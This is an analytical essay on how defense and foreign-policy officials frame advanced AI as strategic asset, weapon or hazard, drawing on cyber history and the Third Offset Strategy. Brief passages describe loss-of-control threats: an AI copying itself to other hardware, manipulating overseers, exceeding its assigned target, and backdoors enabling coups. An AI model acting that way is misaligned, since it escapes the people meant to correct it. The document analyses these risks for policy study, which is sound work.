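# Strategic asset, weapon or catastrophic hazard: how defense and foreign-policy officials frame advanced AI

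## What a frame is, and three ways officials see AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which companies and officials call frontier models, and the systems built on them. Armed forces buy these systems, governments restrict exports of the chips used to train the models, and diplomats argue over what rules should apply.

Defense and foreign-policy officials describe AI in three main ways. Some treat it as a strategic asset, a source of economic and military strength that their country must secure before a rival does. Some treat it as a weapon whose danger depends on who holds it. Others treat it as a hazard that could cause disaster no matter who owns it. A government can switch quickly from one description to another. According to *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a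 Washington think tank, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, affirming that AI could do catastrophic harm. The United States was one of them. Fifteen months later, under a new president, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the administration meant to maintain American dominance in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, cites the speech as a sign of growing interest among the great powers.

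### Frames and securitization

Social scientists call such a description a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a thing and making them stand out, in order to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. A single text need not do all four. His example is American news coverage during the cold war, in which reporters identified foreign civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

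What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it emphasizes. Entman retells an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent took the certain option. Only 22 percent did when the same choice was described as 400 deaths for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die. Entman also cites the American debate before the 1991 war with Iraq. Politicians and commentators argued over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone of standing proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so it never became a respectable option. AI strategies should also be read for what they omit. Their writers may, for example, discuss how to win a race without discussing whether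 to enter one.

Rein and Schon (1991) argue in *Frame-reflective policy discourse* that some policy controversies, including those over nuclear arms, are "relatively immune to resolution by reference to evidence". Each party constructs the problem from a mix of facts, values, theories and interests, so the parties disagree even about what the dispute is. Suppose a laboratory shows that a new AI model is very good at breaking into computers. One official sees a reason to buy it, another to restrict access to it, and a third to delay its successor, though all three accept the test result. The evidence still matters, since the test could have shown that the model was bad at this, but it doesn't settle which of the three responses is right.

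Officials may not believe the frames they use. Braun's *Between representation and narration* shows that scholars who define frames in much the same words use the idea very differently. For Schön and Rein, a frame is a structure of belief beneath a policy position. Braun reads Entman as describing deliberate strategy, although Entman himself allowed that people also frame things without noticing. Public documents seldom show whether officials are expressing a belief or pursuing a strategy. It is safer to treat a frame as a pattern in what officials say and do, and to leave their sincerity open until there is evidence.

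Securitization is a related idea about urgency, developed in the 1990s by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, someone with authority (the securitizing actor) declares that something of value (the referent object, often the state) faces a threat to its survival. If the relevant audience agrees, the government gains permission to take emergency measures outside the ordinary rules. If the audience doesn't agree, the declaration is only a "securitizing move". Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat, but it can't be used to judge whether the threat is real.

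Officials can securitize any of the three frames, so securitization does not compete with them. The nation may be at risk from a competitor's lead or from a terrorist with a powerful model. When humanity as a whole is at risk, scholars speak of macrosecuritization. Not all official talk about AI goes this far. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined twenty-five American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They found two kinds of language in the government texts. The language of threat names an adversary and argues for exceptional measures, while the language of risk concerns diffuse future harms and ordinary precaution. A 2024 State Department statement contained neither. The researchers recommend the language of risk as the better basis for lasting cooperation. They may be right, but a study of how people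 talk cannot establish this.

### Asset, weapon, hazard

The asset frame has the best-developed theory behind it. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, set out to say when a government should call a good or technology "strategic", and put their answer as a rough formula:

*strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization*

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the part of its costs and benefits that firms or single branches of the armed forces ignore in their own decisions, which gives the state a reason to step in. Nationalization is the degree to which those effects help one nation against another. The name is slightly misleading, since it has nothing to do with public ownership. Because the factors multiply, a very low score on any of them makes the asset's strategic level low. Basic medical research is useful, and firms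 spend too little on it, but its results spread easily to rival countries, which limits its strategic level.

Ding and Dafoe describe several ways an asset can become strategic. Aircraft engines have such high barriers to entry that early leaders stay ahead. Railroads in the nineteenth century raised productivity across the whole American economy, and no single company could capture all of that gain. In the First World War, nitrates, an ingredient of explosives, came mainly from Chile, and a British blockade could cut Germany off from them. Ding and Dafoe think AI has something in common with all three but most resembles the railroads. Officials tend to use the word "strategic" freely, and the theory was meant to make them more disciplined. In the 1980s, American analysts worried about a trade deficit in "high-tech" industries, a category that included scales and cash registers.

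The asset frame is defined above all by the presence of a rival, since without one AI would still be valuable but there would be no one to fall behind. In this frame, the danger is a rival's lead, success is one's own lead, and the natural policies are investment, rapid adoption and denying competitors the technology.

Under the weapon frame, AI is a means of attack, and the danger depends on who holds it and how they use it. Success means keeping it from dangerous holders and getting everyone else to follow accepted rules. One would expect this frame to lead to rules of use, efforts against proliferation, and verification, or checks that others comply. But officials have never settled what makes an AI system a weapon. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose to decide this by intent and capability, with reference to a system's effects and the law of armed conflict. They argue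 that American policy has instead relied on a stand-in, the computing power used to train a model. They point out that small systems built for one task can also be weapons, and that a threshold with no definition behind it is easy to renegotiate when domestic priorities shift. The argument then becomes about industrial competitiveness, so a control that began in the weapon frame can end up in the asset frame without anyone announcing the change.

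Officials who use the hazard frame see AI as something that can cause disaster whoever holds it. Other states, even hostile ones, could be victims as well as culprits. The aim is to prevent disaster anywhere, through testing, sharing information about incidents, limits on development and joint restraint. An official can hold this view without expecting human extinction. CNAS calls an event catastrophic if it demands the highest level of state response and cannot at first be managed, and existential if it would overwhelm every state's ability to respond. The primer advises security officials to attend to catastrophic events, which it describes as nearer and less speculative than existential ones.

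| | Asset frame | Weapon frame | Hazard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A source of economic and military advantage | A means of attack | A possible cause of disaster in anyone's hands |
| What threatens | A rival that pulls ahead | Hostile holders and unlawful uses | Accidents and loss of control |
| Who deserves blame | Those who let the country fall behind | Those who attack with AI or pass it on | Anyone who builds or deploys it recklessly |
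| What counts as success | A lasting lead | Trusted holders who keep to rules | No disaster, at home or abroad |
| Expected policies | Investment, adoption, denial to rivals | Use rules, non-proliferation, verification | Testing, incident sharing, limits on development, joint restraint |

A policy can hint at the frame behind it, but different frames can produce the same policy. A ban on chip sales to a rival fits the asset frame if the aim is to hold back the rival's whole economy, and the weapon frame if the aim is to keep a particular means of attack from its armed forces. The ban's exemptions can help show which aim officials have. An official worried about weapons could allow sales to civilian buyers once inspections worked, while one who wants to preserve a lead would have little reason to allow them.

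Vocabulary is an even worse clue. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China and found that "safety" is associated with health in the European texts, robustness in the American ones and stability in the Chinese ones. The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Governments that share a commitment to "AI safety" may therefore agree on little.

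### Would the danger vanish if only one side had it?

A thought experiment identifies an official's frame better than a word search does. The test is whether the danger the official describes would disappear if only their own side had the technology. Under the asset frame it would, under the weapon frame it would depend on who held the technology and how they used it, and under the hazard frame it would remain. The answer is informative even if nobody thinks such a monopoly is feasible.

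Frontier models can now find unknown flaws in widely used software, an ability that US officials had to confront in 2026. An official who sees AI as an asset fears that a rival's intelligence service will find the flaws first. That fear goes away if only the official's own agencies have the model, because they can repair networks at home and break into the rival's at leisure. An official who sees AI as a weapon is only partly reassured, because it still matters which agency has the model and under what rules. A corrupt contractor could break into a hospital's software with the same model that an engineer uses to fix it. An official who sees AI as a hazard worries about dangers that remain even if only one country has the model. The model might go beyond the system its operators told it to examine, or an attack program might spread through software that both sides run and return to the country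 that launched it.

The hazard frame lends itself to joint restraint because it leads Washington and Beijing to the same conclusion. If both hold the asset frame, they can reach opposite conclusions, since each would feel safe only if it had the model and the other did not.

The thought experiment also separates misuse from loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI. Loss of control is when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, treats terrorism (including biological attacks and cyberattacks on infrastructure), loss of control and competition between states as separate problems. Amadori and colleagues list several ways people might lose control: a system could copy itself onto other hardware, manipulate the people who oversee it, or become so useful that institutions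 hand over one decision after another. Misuse depends on who holds the AI because it requires a person with bad intentions, while loss of control can happen in any of these ways without an enemy.

Terrorist misuse is hard to classify, but it fits the weapon frame because the remedy is to keep AI away from certain people. Officials of rival states can agree that nobody wants an extremist group to shut down a power grid using a model that finds software flaws, and they often call this a shared hazard. Yet most of the danger would be gone if only one's own side had the model. The states share an interest in stopping terrorists, but that does not mean the technology is dangerous whoever holds it. The nuclear powers cooperated for decades to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without ever supposing that their own arsenals were as bad as a terrorist's bomb. This distinction matters in practice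 because a joint statement about terrorists commits no government to limit its own models.

The CNAS primer is hard to classify for a different reason. It covers catastrophes such as financial meltdowns caused by AI trading and accidental exchanges of fire, which could still happen under an American monopoly, so it belongs in the hazard frame. But CNAS also finds an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China", because of the Communist Party's haste, its record in handling crises and its censorship of news about accidents. On that view, an American monopoly would remove much of the danger, though not all of it. CNAS still treats AI as a hazard, but it also assumes that its own side is the careful one. A reader who doubts that assumption can still accept the rest of the analysis.

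The phrase "one's own side" is also a problem. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls an extremely capable system turns it against the government it was supposed to serve, perhaps through a backdoor an engineer has hidden in it. A national monopoly would not help and might make things worse. The weapon frame still covers this danger, because it depends on who holds the system, provided that officials look for dangerous holders inside the state as well as outside it.

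### Why AI invites rival frames

Officials have more room to disagree about whether AI is a weapon than about whether a torpedo is, partly because AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. A program that finds a software flaw so that the maker can repair it has also done most of what an attacker would need to do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells connect this dual use with the American habit of treating AI as a matter of national security, while AI's wide reach has led others to treat it as a problem for all countries.

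AI is also general-purpose, so each ministry sees different uses for it. Ding and Dafoe compare it to electricity, which took decades and many complementary inventions to change manufacturing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, reports that scholars agree an AI technology race could include an arms race in military applications. The arms race would be one part of a larger contest, and an official who sees only that part will call AI as a whole a weapon.

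Finally, private companies build most AI, and they have their own views. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that the country's economic and security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". The paper argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, the case against regulation becomes nearly irresistible. The companies stand to benefit from less regulation, which is a reason to treat that case with care but does not make it false. Company leaders have also supported the hazard frame. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

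### Frames and forecasts

These frames are different from predictions. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion about the future into three doctrines. The first two concern superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. According to the dominance doctrine, whoever builds it first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. According to the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of it, and humanity will die out or permanently lose its power to decide its own future. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power.

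The doctrines do not correspond one-to-one with the frames, because they are forecasts and don't prescribe a response. An official who accepts the dominance doctrine will want to spend more if their country is ahead, but will want a treaty if it cannot win. The replacement doctrine, the least dramatic of the three, supports the asset frame, since Ding and Dafoe's argument rests on the slow spread of a useful technology and doesn't require superintelligence. Experts also combine the forecasts, and Amadori and colleagues note that many who mainly expect dominance also see a significant chance of catastrophe.

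Still, what officials expect limits which frames they can sensibly hold. The dominance and extinction doctrines disagree mainly about whether the operators of a superintelligent system could control it. An official who became convinced that nobody could would find the asset frame hard to defend, since there is no advantage in being first to build a system nobody can control. With proof that operators could control it, an official could still sensibly hold either the asset or the weapon frame.

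## Cyberspace as a warfighting domain, a weapon and a shared vulnerability

In the 2010s, before AI became a main concern, officials framed cyberspace (the world's computer networks and the software that runs on them) in roughly the same three ways, as an asset, a weapon and a hazard. They described it as a domain of warfare in which their country needed the upper hand. They treated certain programs as weapons to keep away from certain buyers. They also knew that friends and enemies ran the same flawed software, which gave everyone some reason to repair it.

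### A domain of warfare

In *Defending a New Domain* (2010), published in *Foreign Affairs*, US Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn revealed that in 2008 a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on a flash drive, which someone plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code spread unnoticed through classified networks. Lynn wrote that the Pentagon now formally recognized cyberspace as a domain of warfare, as critical to military operations as land, sea, air and space.

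Much of the article fits the asset frame. Lynn called military information technology "a national strategic asset in its own right". He thought the theft of intellectual property might be the most serious long-term threat, because military strength depends on economic vitality. He also wanted the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster. It took an average of 81 months to get a new computer system working after first funding it, while Apple had developed the iPhone in 24 months. Lynn doubted that arms control could work, because states could not identify attackers reliably enough to verify compliance. He suggested in parentheses that international norms might instead be modeled on public health, an idea closer to the hazard frame.

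Calling cyberspace a "domain" had practical consequences because armed forces organize, train and buy equipment by domain, and a new one requires people and money. In its first cyberspace strategy, the Department of Defense (2011) set out five initiatives, the first of which was to treat cyberspace as an operational domain and "take full advantage of cyberspace's potential". Lynn said that the United States reserved the right to answer a serious cyberattack with military force, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Issues Cyber Strategy*.

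By then the domain had its own command. US Cyber Command began work in May 2010, led by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Lynn cited the link between network defense and signals intelligence as one of the main reasons for creating the command. Sharing a leader helps the command use the NSA's intelligence, but the two jobs can conflict. Spies want to stay hidden in a foreign network for years, while an attack usually reveals the intruder and ends the access. In 2013 a presidential review group recommended separate leaders, but President Obama kept one person in both jobs.

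NATO recognized cyberspace as a domain of operations at its Warsaw summit in 2016, but the allies described their own task there as defensive. American doctrine, meanwhile, was becoming less defensive. In 2011 Lynn had insisted that "the thrust of the strategy is defensive", according to the Pentagon news report *Lynn: Cyber Strategy's Thrust is Defensive*. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy introduced "defend forward", under which American forces disrupt hostile activity at its source, in other people's networks, even when that activity falls well short of armed conflict. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian company known for political trolling, an operation President Trump later confirmed.

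The change of words came with a change of policy, but it is hard to say which caused which, since the 2008 breach had already given the Pentagon a reason to reorganize. Some specialists thought the word "domain" was misleading. Martin Libicki, in *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012), argued that it encourages officers to look for a cyber equivalent of air superiority. Networks are man-made and their owners can rebuild them, so much of defense consists of fixing one's own systems. Even the Army's Strategic Studies Institute, in a study of the 2011 strategy, acknowledged that cyberspace differs from the older domains because its threats are stealthy and hard to attribute.

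### Stuxnet and the attempt to control hacking tools

In June 2010, shortly before Lynn's article appeared, a Belarusian antivirus company found the program now known as Stuxnet, which came closer than any before it to being a weapon in the ordinary sense. It searched for the particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. When it found that arrangement, it changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists traced the program to the United States and Israel, and neither government has officially acknowledged it.

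Stuxnet also spread beyond its target, reaching roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. It did no physical damage elsewhere because its designers had made it check for its target first. This care supports the argument, in the weapon frame, that much depends on who holds a weapon and how they use it. But once the program had spread, anyone could take it apart and learn from it. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid doubted that even Stuxnet was war and classed it as sabotage. He argued that no cyberattack had yet combined violence, a political purpose and an openly declared author.

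Governments that see a technology as a weapon usually try to stop it from spreading. They tried to do this with hacking tools in December 2013 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 41 states at the time coordinated their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Arrangement is not a treaty, and each member puts the common list into its own law. The members acted less because of Stuxnet than because of the discovery, after the Arab uprisings of 2011, that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

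The members added a category called "intrusion software", meaning software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then either to extract or alter data or to change a program's normal execution path so that it follows an outsider's instructions. They controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the "technology", or know-how, for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because the owner of an infected phone would then have needed a licence to take it abroad.

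Security researchers objected mostly to the last part. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to prove to the software's maker that it is serious, and the usual proof is an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to take over the program. Because an exploit changes the program's normal path of execution, explaining one to a maker in another country could count as exporting the technology for intrusion software. The controls exempted published information, but a researcher who publishes a flaw before the maker has repaired it exposes every user. Under American export law, even telling a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export.

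In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a draft rule that was stricter than the Wassenaar text. It would in principle have refused licences for products that could use flaws unknown to the maker. The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google said it might have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. The department withdrew the draft within months, and in 2016 the government asked its partners to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the control on software. The United States put its version into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

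Supporters of the controls could argue that the goal was sound and only the drafting had failed, and the amended text suggests they were right. The drafting was difficult because the text identified a weapon by what the software did, and defenders' software does many of the same things. Putting software on the control list also did not guarantee that governments would restrict its export. Italy applied the controls but still gave Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments, a general licence to export to dozens of countries, which it revoked only in 2016.

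### EternalBlue and WannaCry

A government that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software can keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers, but that leaves its own hospitals and banks exposed. Or it can tell the maker, who will issue a patch that makes everyone safer, including the government's targets. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had no days to fix it. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, describe the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days. They note that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them.

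One such flaw, which the NSA kept for years, was in the part of Microsoft Windows that lets computers share files over a network. The agency's exploit for it, EternalBlue, let an attacker run code on any vulnerable machine within reach, without a password or a mistake by the user. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. They also said that some colleagues had wondered whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep.

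In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. One month later the group published EternalBlue, which let anyone download it and use it as a weapon.

On 12 May 2017 attackers released WannaCry, a program that combined EternalBlue with ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Each infected computer searched for others and infected them, so the attackers didn't need to choose their victims. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts. Some diverted ambulances, and the service later estimated that it had cancelled 19,000 appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher,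 limited the damage when he noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address before it did anything else. He registered the address, and most copies shut down. In December the US government blamed North Korea for the attack.

The hospitals could have installed the patch two months earlier, and most of those affected ran versions of Windows that Microsoft still supported. Blame could therefore fall on the attackers, the thieves who leaked the tool, the agency that kept the flaw secret, the company that wrote the faulty software or the administrators who left it unpatched. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military and asked governments to report flaws to manufacturers instead of stockpiling them. The comparison treats the tool as a weapon, but reporting a flaw helps adversaries protect themselves too, which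 nobody expects a military to do with its missiles. Smith's request makes sense because Microsoft had customers on every side.

If only the NSA had held the EternalBlue exploit, the hospitals would have been largely safe from it, which puts EternalBlue closer to the weapon frame than the phrase "shared vulnerability" suggests. The argument for treating it as a hazard is that even if the NSA alone had the exploit, the underlying flaw was in hundreds of millions of computers, and another state or a criminal could find it at any time.

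### Deciding whether to keep a flaw

The US government had a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but had said little about it in public. In November 2017 it released a 14-page charter for the process. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), the release responded to demands for openness that had grown after the Shadow Brokers leak. The Washington Times (2017) also linked it to concern about stolen tools that attackers had since used around the world.

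Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other members of a review board, who have five working days to say whether they agree with the agency's recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If discussion doesn't settle a disagreement, the board votes, and the losing side can appeal to the National Security Council. The board has members from ten departments and agencies: the Pentagon, the CIA, the intelligence director's office, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Justice, Homeland Security and the White House budget office.

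Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to discover the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. They also consider how American companies and foreign relations might be affected if it became known that the government had kept the flaw secret. The members include officials who see such a flaw as an asset and others who see it as a hazard, so they must argue the case with each other. The charter states a general preference for disclosure.

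It also leaves gaps. Agencies can withhold a flaw from review if they learned of it from a foreign partner or bought it under a confidentiality agreement. The government later reported that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten they had earlier chosen to keep secret, but it did not say how many they still held. The charter also does not bind future presidents. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes Andi Wilson of the think tank New America as saying, "This is policy not law." A bill that senators introduced in May 2017 to write the process into law did not pass.

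The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how soon someone else will find it, and researchers have disagreed about that. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined a private stock of more than 200 zero-days and found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 6 percent of such flaws in a given year. *Taking Stock*, published the same year by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined flaws in browsers and phones and put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent. A spy agency can expect to use most of its flaws for years if the lower figure is right, but a large stock is much harder to justify if the higher one is.

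Both estimates predate AI models that find software flaws. These models weaken the case for keeping flaws secret, because if many people can run a capable model on the same software, they are likely to find the same ones. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports this prospect. The American process, in which a committee debates flaws one at a time, was not designed for thousands of them, and Healey and Daniel argue that the coming surge in discoveries requires changes to it.

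### Norms at the United Nations

A UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended eleven voluntary norms for all states. For example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack the teams that respond to its computer emergencies. Two of the norms reflect the weapon and hazard frames. Under one, states should "prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT [information and communications technology] tools and techniques", and under the next, they should encourage the reporting of flaws and share the remedies (ICT4Peace, *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report*, 2021).

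Grigsby observed in *The 2015 GGE Report* that the United States had already been promoting several of the norms and that much of the text was recycled. Such agreements between rivals are still rare, but this one did not restrain them much. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to follow the norms, hackers whom Western governments later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers. The norm on reporting flaws is also loose enough to fit very different policies. The United States can keep flaws secret and still say that it encourages reporting. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, which may speed up repairs but also gives the state early knowledge of flaws it could exploit.

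A later group of experts ended without agreement in June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, because its members disputed how international law, including the right of self-defense, applies to cyberspace. For a time the UN ran two parallel groups, one proposed by the United States and one by Russia. In July 2025 all states agreed to replace these temporary bodies with a permanent one, the Global Mechanism. It works in five-year cycles and held its first full session in New York in July 2026.

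States in the UN Global Mechanism remain divided between those that want to carry out the existing norms and those that want new legal obligations, and any of them can veto a decision because decisions require consensus, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Russia pressed for binding agreements again in July, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), which gives the Russian side's account. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to take part. A single objection was enough, and no reason was required. Many of those organizations run or defend the networks under discussion. Two working groups, one on specific threats and one on helping countries build their defenses, will first meet on 7 December 2026, according to the schedule of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

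At the July session, delegates from France, Japan and Brazil, among others, described AI as a force multiplier that finds flaws automatically and lets less skilled attackers do more, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Some delegations also asked the new body not to duplicate AI talks elsewhere in the UN. Its first chair, from El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's separate dialogue on AI governance. EU Cyber Direct sees an opportunity in this overlap, but expects the two sets of talks to run side by side unless states deliberately connect them.

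### How far the comparison with AI holds

*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) looks to these efforts for lessons about military AI. Some transfer easily. Like exploits, AI is dual-use, so a rule that defines dangerous AI by its technical features risks repeating the Wassenaar mistake of restricting defenders first. Secrecy is a problem in both fields because inspectors cannot count software from the air. Private companies own most of the technology and often learn of a danger before any government does, as when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026. Attribution also remains slow. Lynn wrote that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus usually doesn't, and Washington took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry.

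The largest difference between a leaked exploit and a stolen AI model is what can be done afterward. Nobody could recall EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had published it, but Microsoft's patch made it useless against every computer that installed the update. A company can cut off customers who use a model on its servers, but it can't shut down or update a stolen copy of the weights. Defenders can patch each flaw the stolen model finds, but the thief can keep using it to look for others. Preventing theft is therefore more important for a model than it was for any single exploit, which is one argument for controls on model weights.

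Matthijs Maas, who reviewed dozens of analogies for AI in *AI Is Like…* (2023), warns that adopting one without scrutiny can narrow the policies officials consider. The comparison with cyberspace could narrow the policies they consider for loss of control. Stuxnet and WannaCry spread further than anyone directed, but they followed fixed instructions, and cyber diplomats mostly argued about how states and criminals would use such programs. EU Cyber Direct points out that AI introduces kinds of autonomy that strain norms written for human-directed conduct. If an AI agent broke into a power company without orders, investigators would have to establish whose it was and whether anyone had meant it to attack. Under the 2015 norms, a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" such an attack, but the state that ran the agent might truthfully say it had done neither.

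## The Third Offset Strategy and AI as military advantage

In 2014, Pentagon officials were looking for technologies that would restore American military superiority over China and Russia, and they settled largely on AI. Their plan, the Third Offset Strategy, is an early and unusually complete example of framing AI as a strategic asset. The officials named the rivals, explained how the United States had lost ground to them, and proposed a way to regain the lead.

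An offset makes up for an enemy's strength with a strength of a different kind. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its main allies in Europe. President Eisenhower thought that tripling Western forces would cripple the American economy, so he relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation. According to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the Pentagon's joint history office, the threat became less believable once the Soviet Union had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back.

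In the 1970s officials turned to precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors, planning to destroy the second wave of a Soviet invasion far behind the front. William Perry, who ran Pentagon research, told Congress that the United States would not have to compete "tank for tank". When an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army within six weeks in 1991, supporters thought the war had proved Perry right. But Iraq was far weaker than the Soviet Union, which never tested either offset by invading Western Europe. The labels "First" and "Second" Offset came later, mostly from people who wanted a third. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official who admired their work, called the history a "myth" that had helped people think more freely.

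### How AI came to the center

Robert Work, a retired Marine artillery officer who became deputy secretary of defense in May 2014, was the main architect of the third offset. He borrowed the idea of an offset from a YouTube video in which Paul Kaminski, a leader of the stealth program, explained how the United States had twice used technology to make up for Soviet advantages. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the effort on 15 November 2014 as the Defense Innovation Initiative, and said he expected it to become a "game-changing third 'offset' strategy". President Obama announced Hagel's resignation nine days later. According to CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014), the initiative had been Work's brainchild.

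Hagel's list of promising technologies included robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and 3D printing, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014). Work narrowed the list. He was impressed by a study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, though its members admitted they could demonstrate little. Work summarized their view as "we can't prove it but we believe we are at an inflection point" (Pellerin, 2015).

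### The five building blocks

*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) sets out five "building blocks." Work gave the speech at CNAS, the think tank he had led before returning to the Pentagon.

The first was learning systems, for tasks that people do too slowly, such as answering a cyberattack or a large missile raid. Work's example was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and ignores those headed for empty ground, according to *Pentagon Official Details Future Needs to Deter Threats* (2015). It is an odd example, since predicting where a rocket will fall is mostly physics and requires no learning. Work seems to have cared more about how quickly a machine could act than about how it acquired the skill.

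In human–machine collaboration, the machine helps a person decide. The F-35 fighter, for example, combines data from many sensors and shows the pilot a single picture inside the helmet. Assisted human operations use equipment to help a person act, such as an exoskeleton that lets a soldier carry more. Work distinguished this from enhancing the human body, which he feared adversaries would try.

Human–machine combat teams pair people with robots that do part of the fighting. Navy SEALs told a new Pentagon office in Silicon Valley that the first person through a door on a raid tended to get hurt or killed, and asked for better body armor. The office found five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a small drone that could enter a room, map it and locate the people inside. A second drone blew the door open. The contract cost $1.5 million, and the SEALs had the technology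 within months.

The last block was networked weapons that keep working when an enemy jams or hacks their communications. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, for example, can find its target without satellite navigation. Work called these weapons autonomous, while NDU Press (2016) listed them as "semi-autonomous". The distinction affects how much review a weapon needs under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

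### Would an AI lead last, and would it deter?

The case for the strategy was that rivals had matched the United States in precision warfare, that AI could restore the American lead, and that this lead would last and deter war.

According to Strategic Study India (2016), Work said that Russia and China had reached near-parity in guided munitions and in battle networks, the systems that link sensors, commanders and weapons. They also had the advantage of distance, because most American combat power is based in the United States. This described China better than Russia, which fired thousands of missiles at Ukraine after 2022 without winning control of the air. Gentile and colleagues reported what American planners believed about Russian and Chinese strength but did not check it against intelligence assessments.

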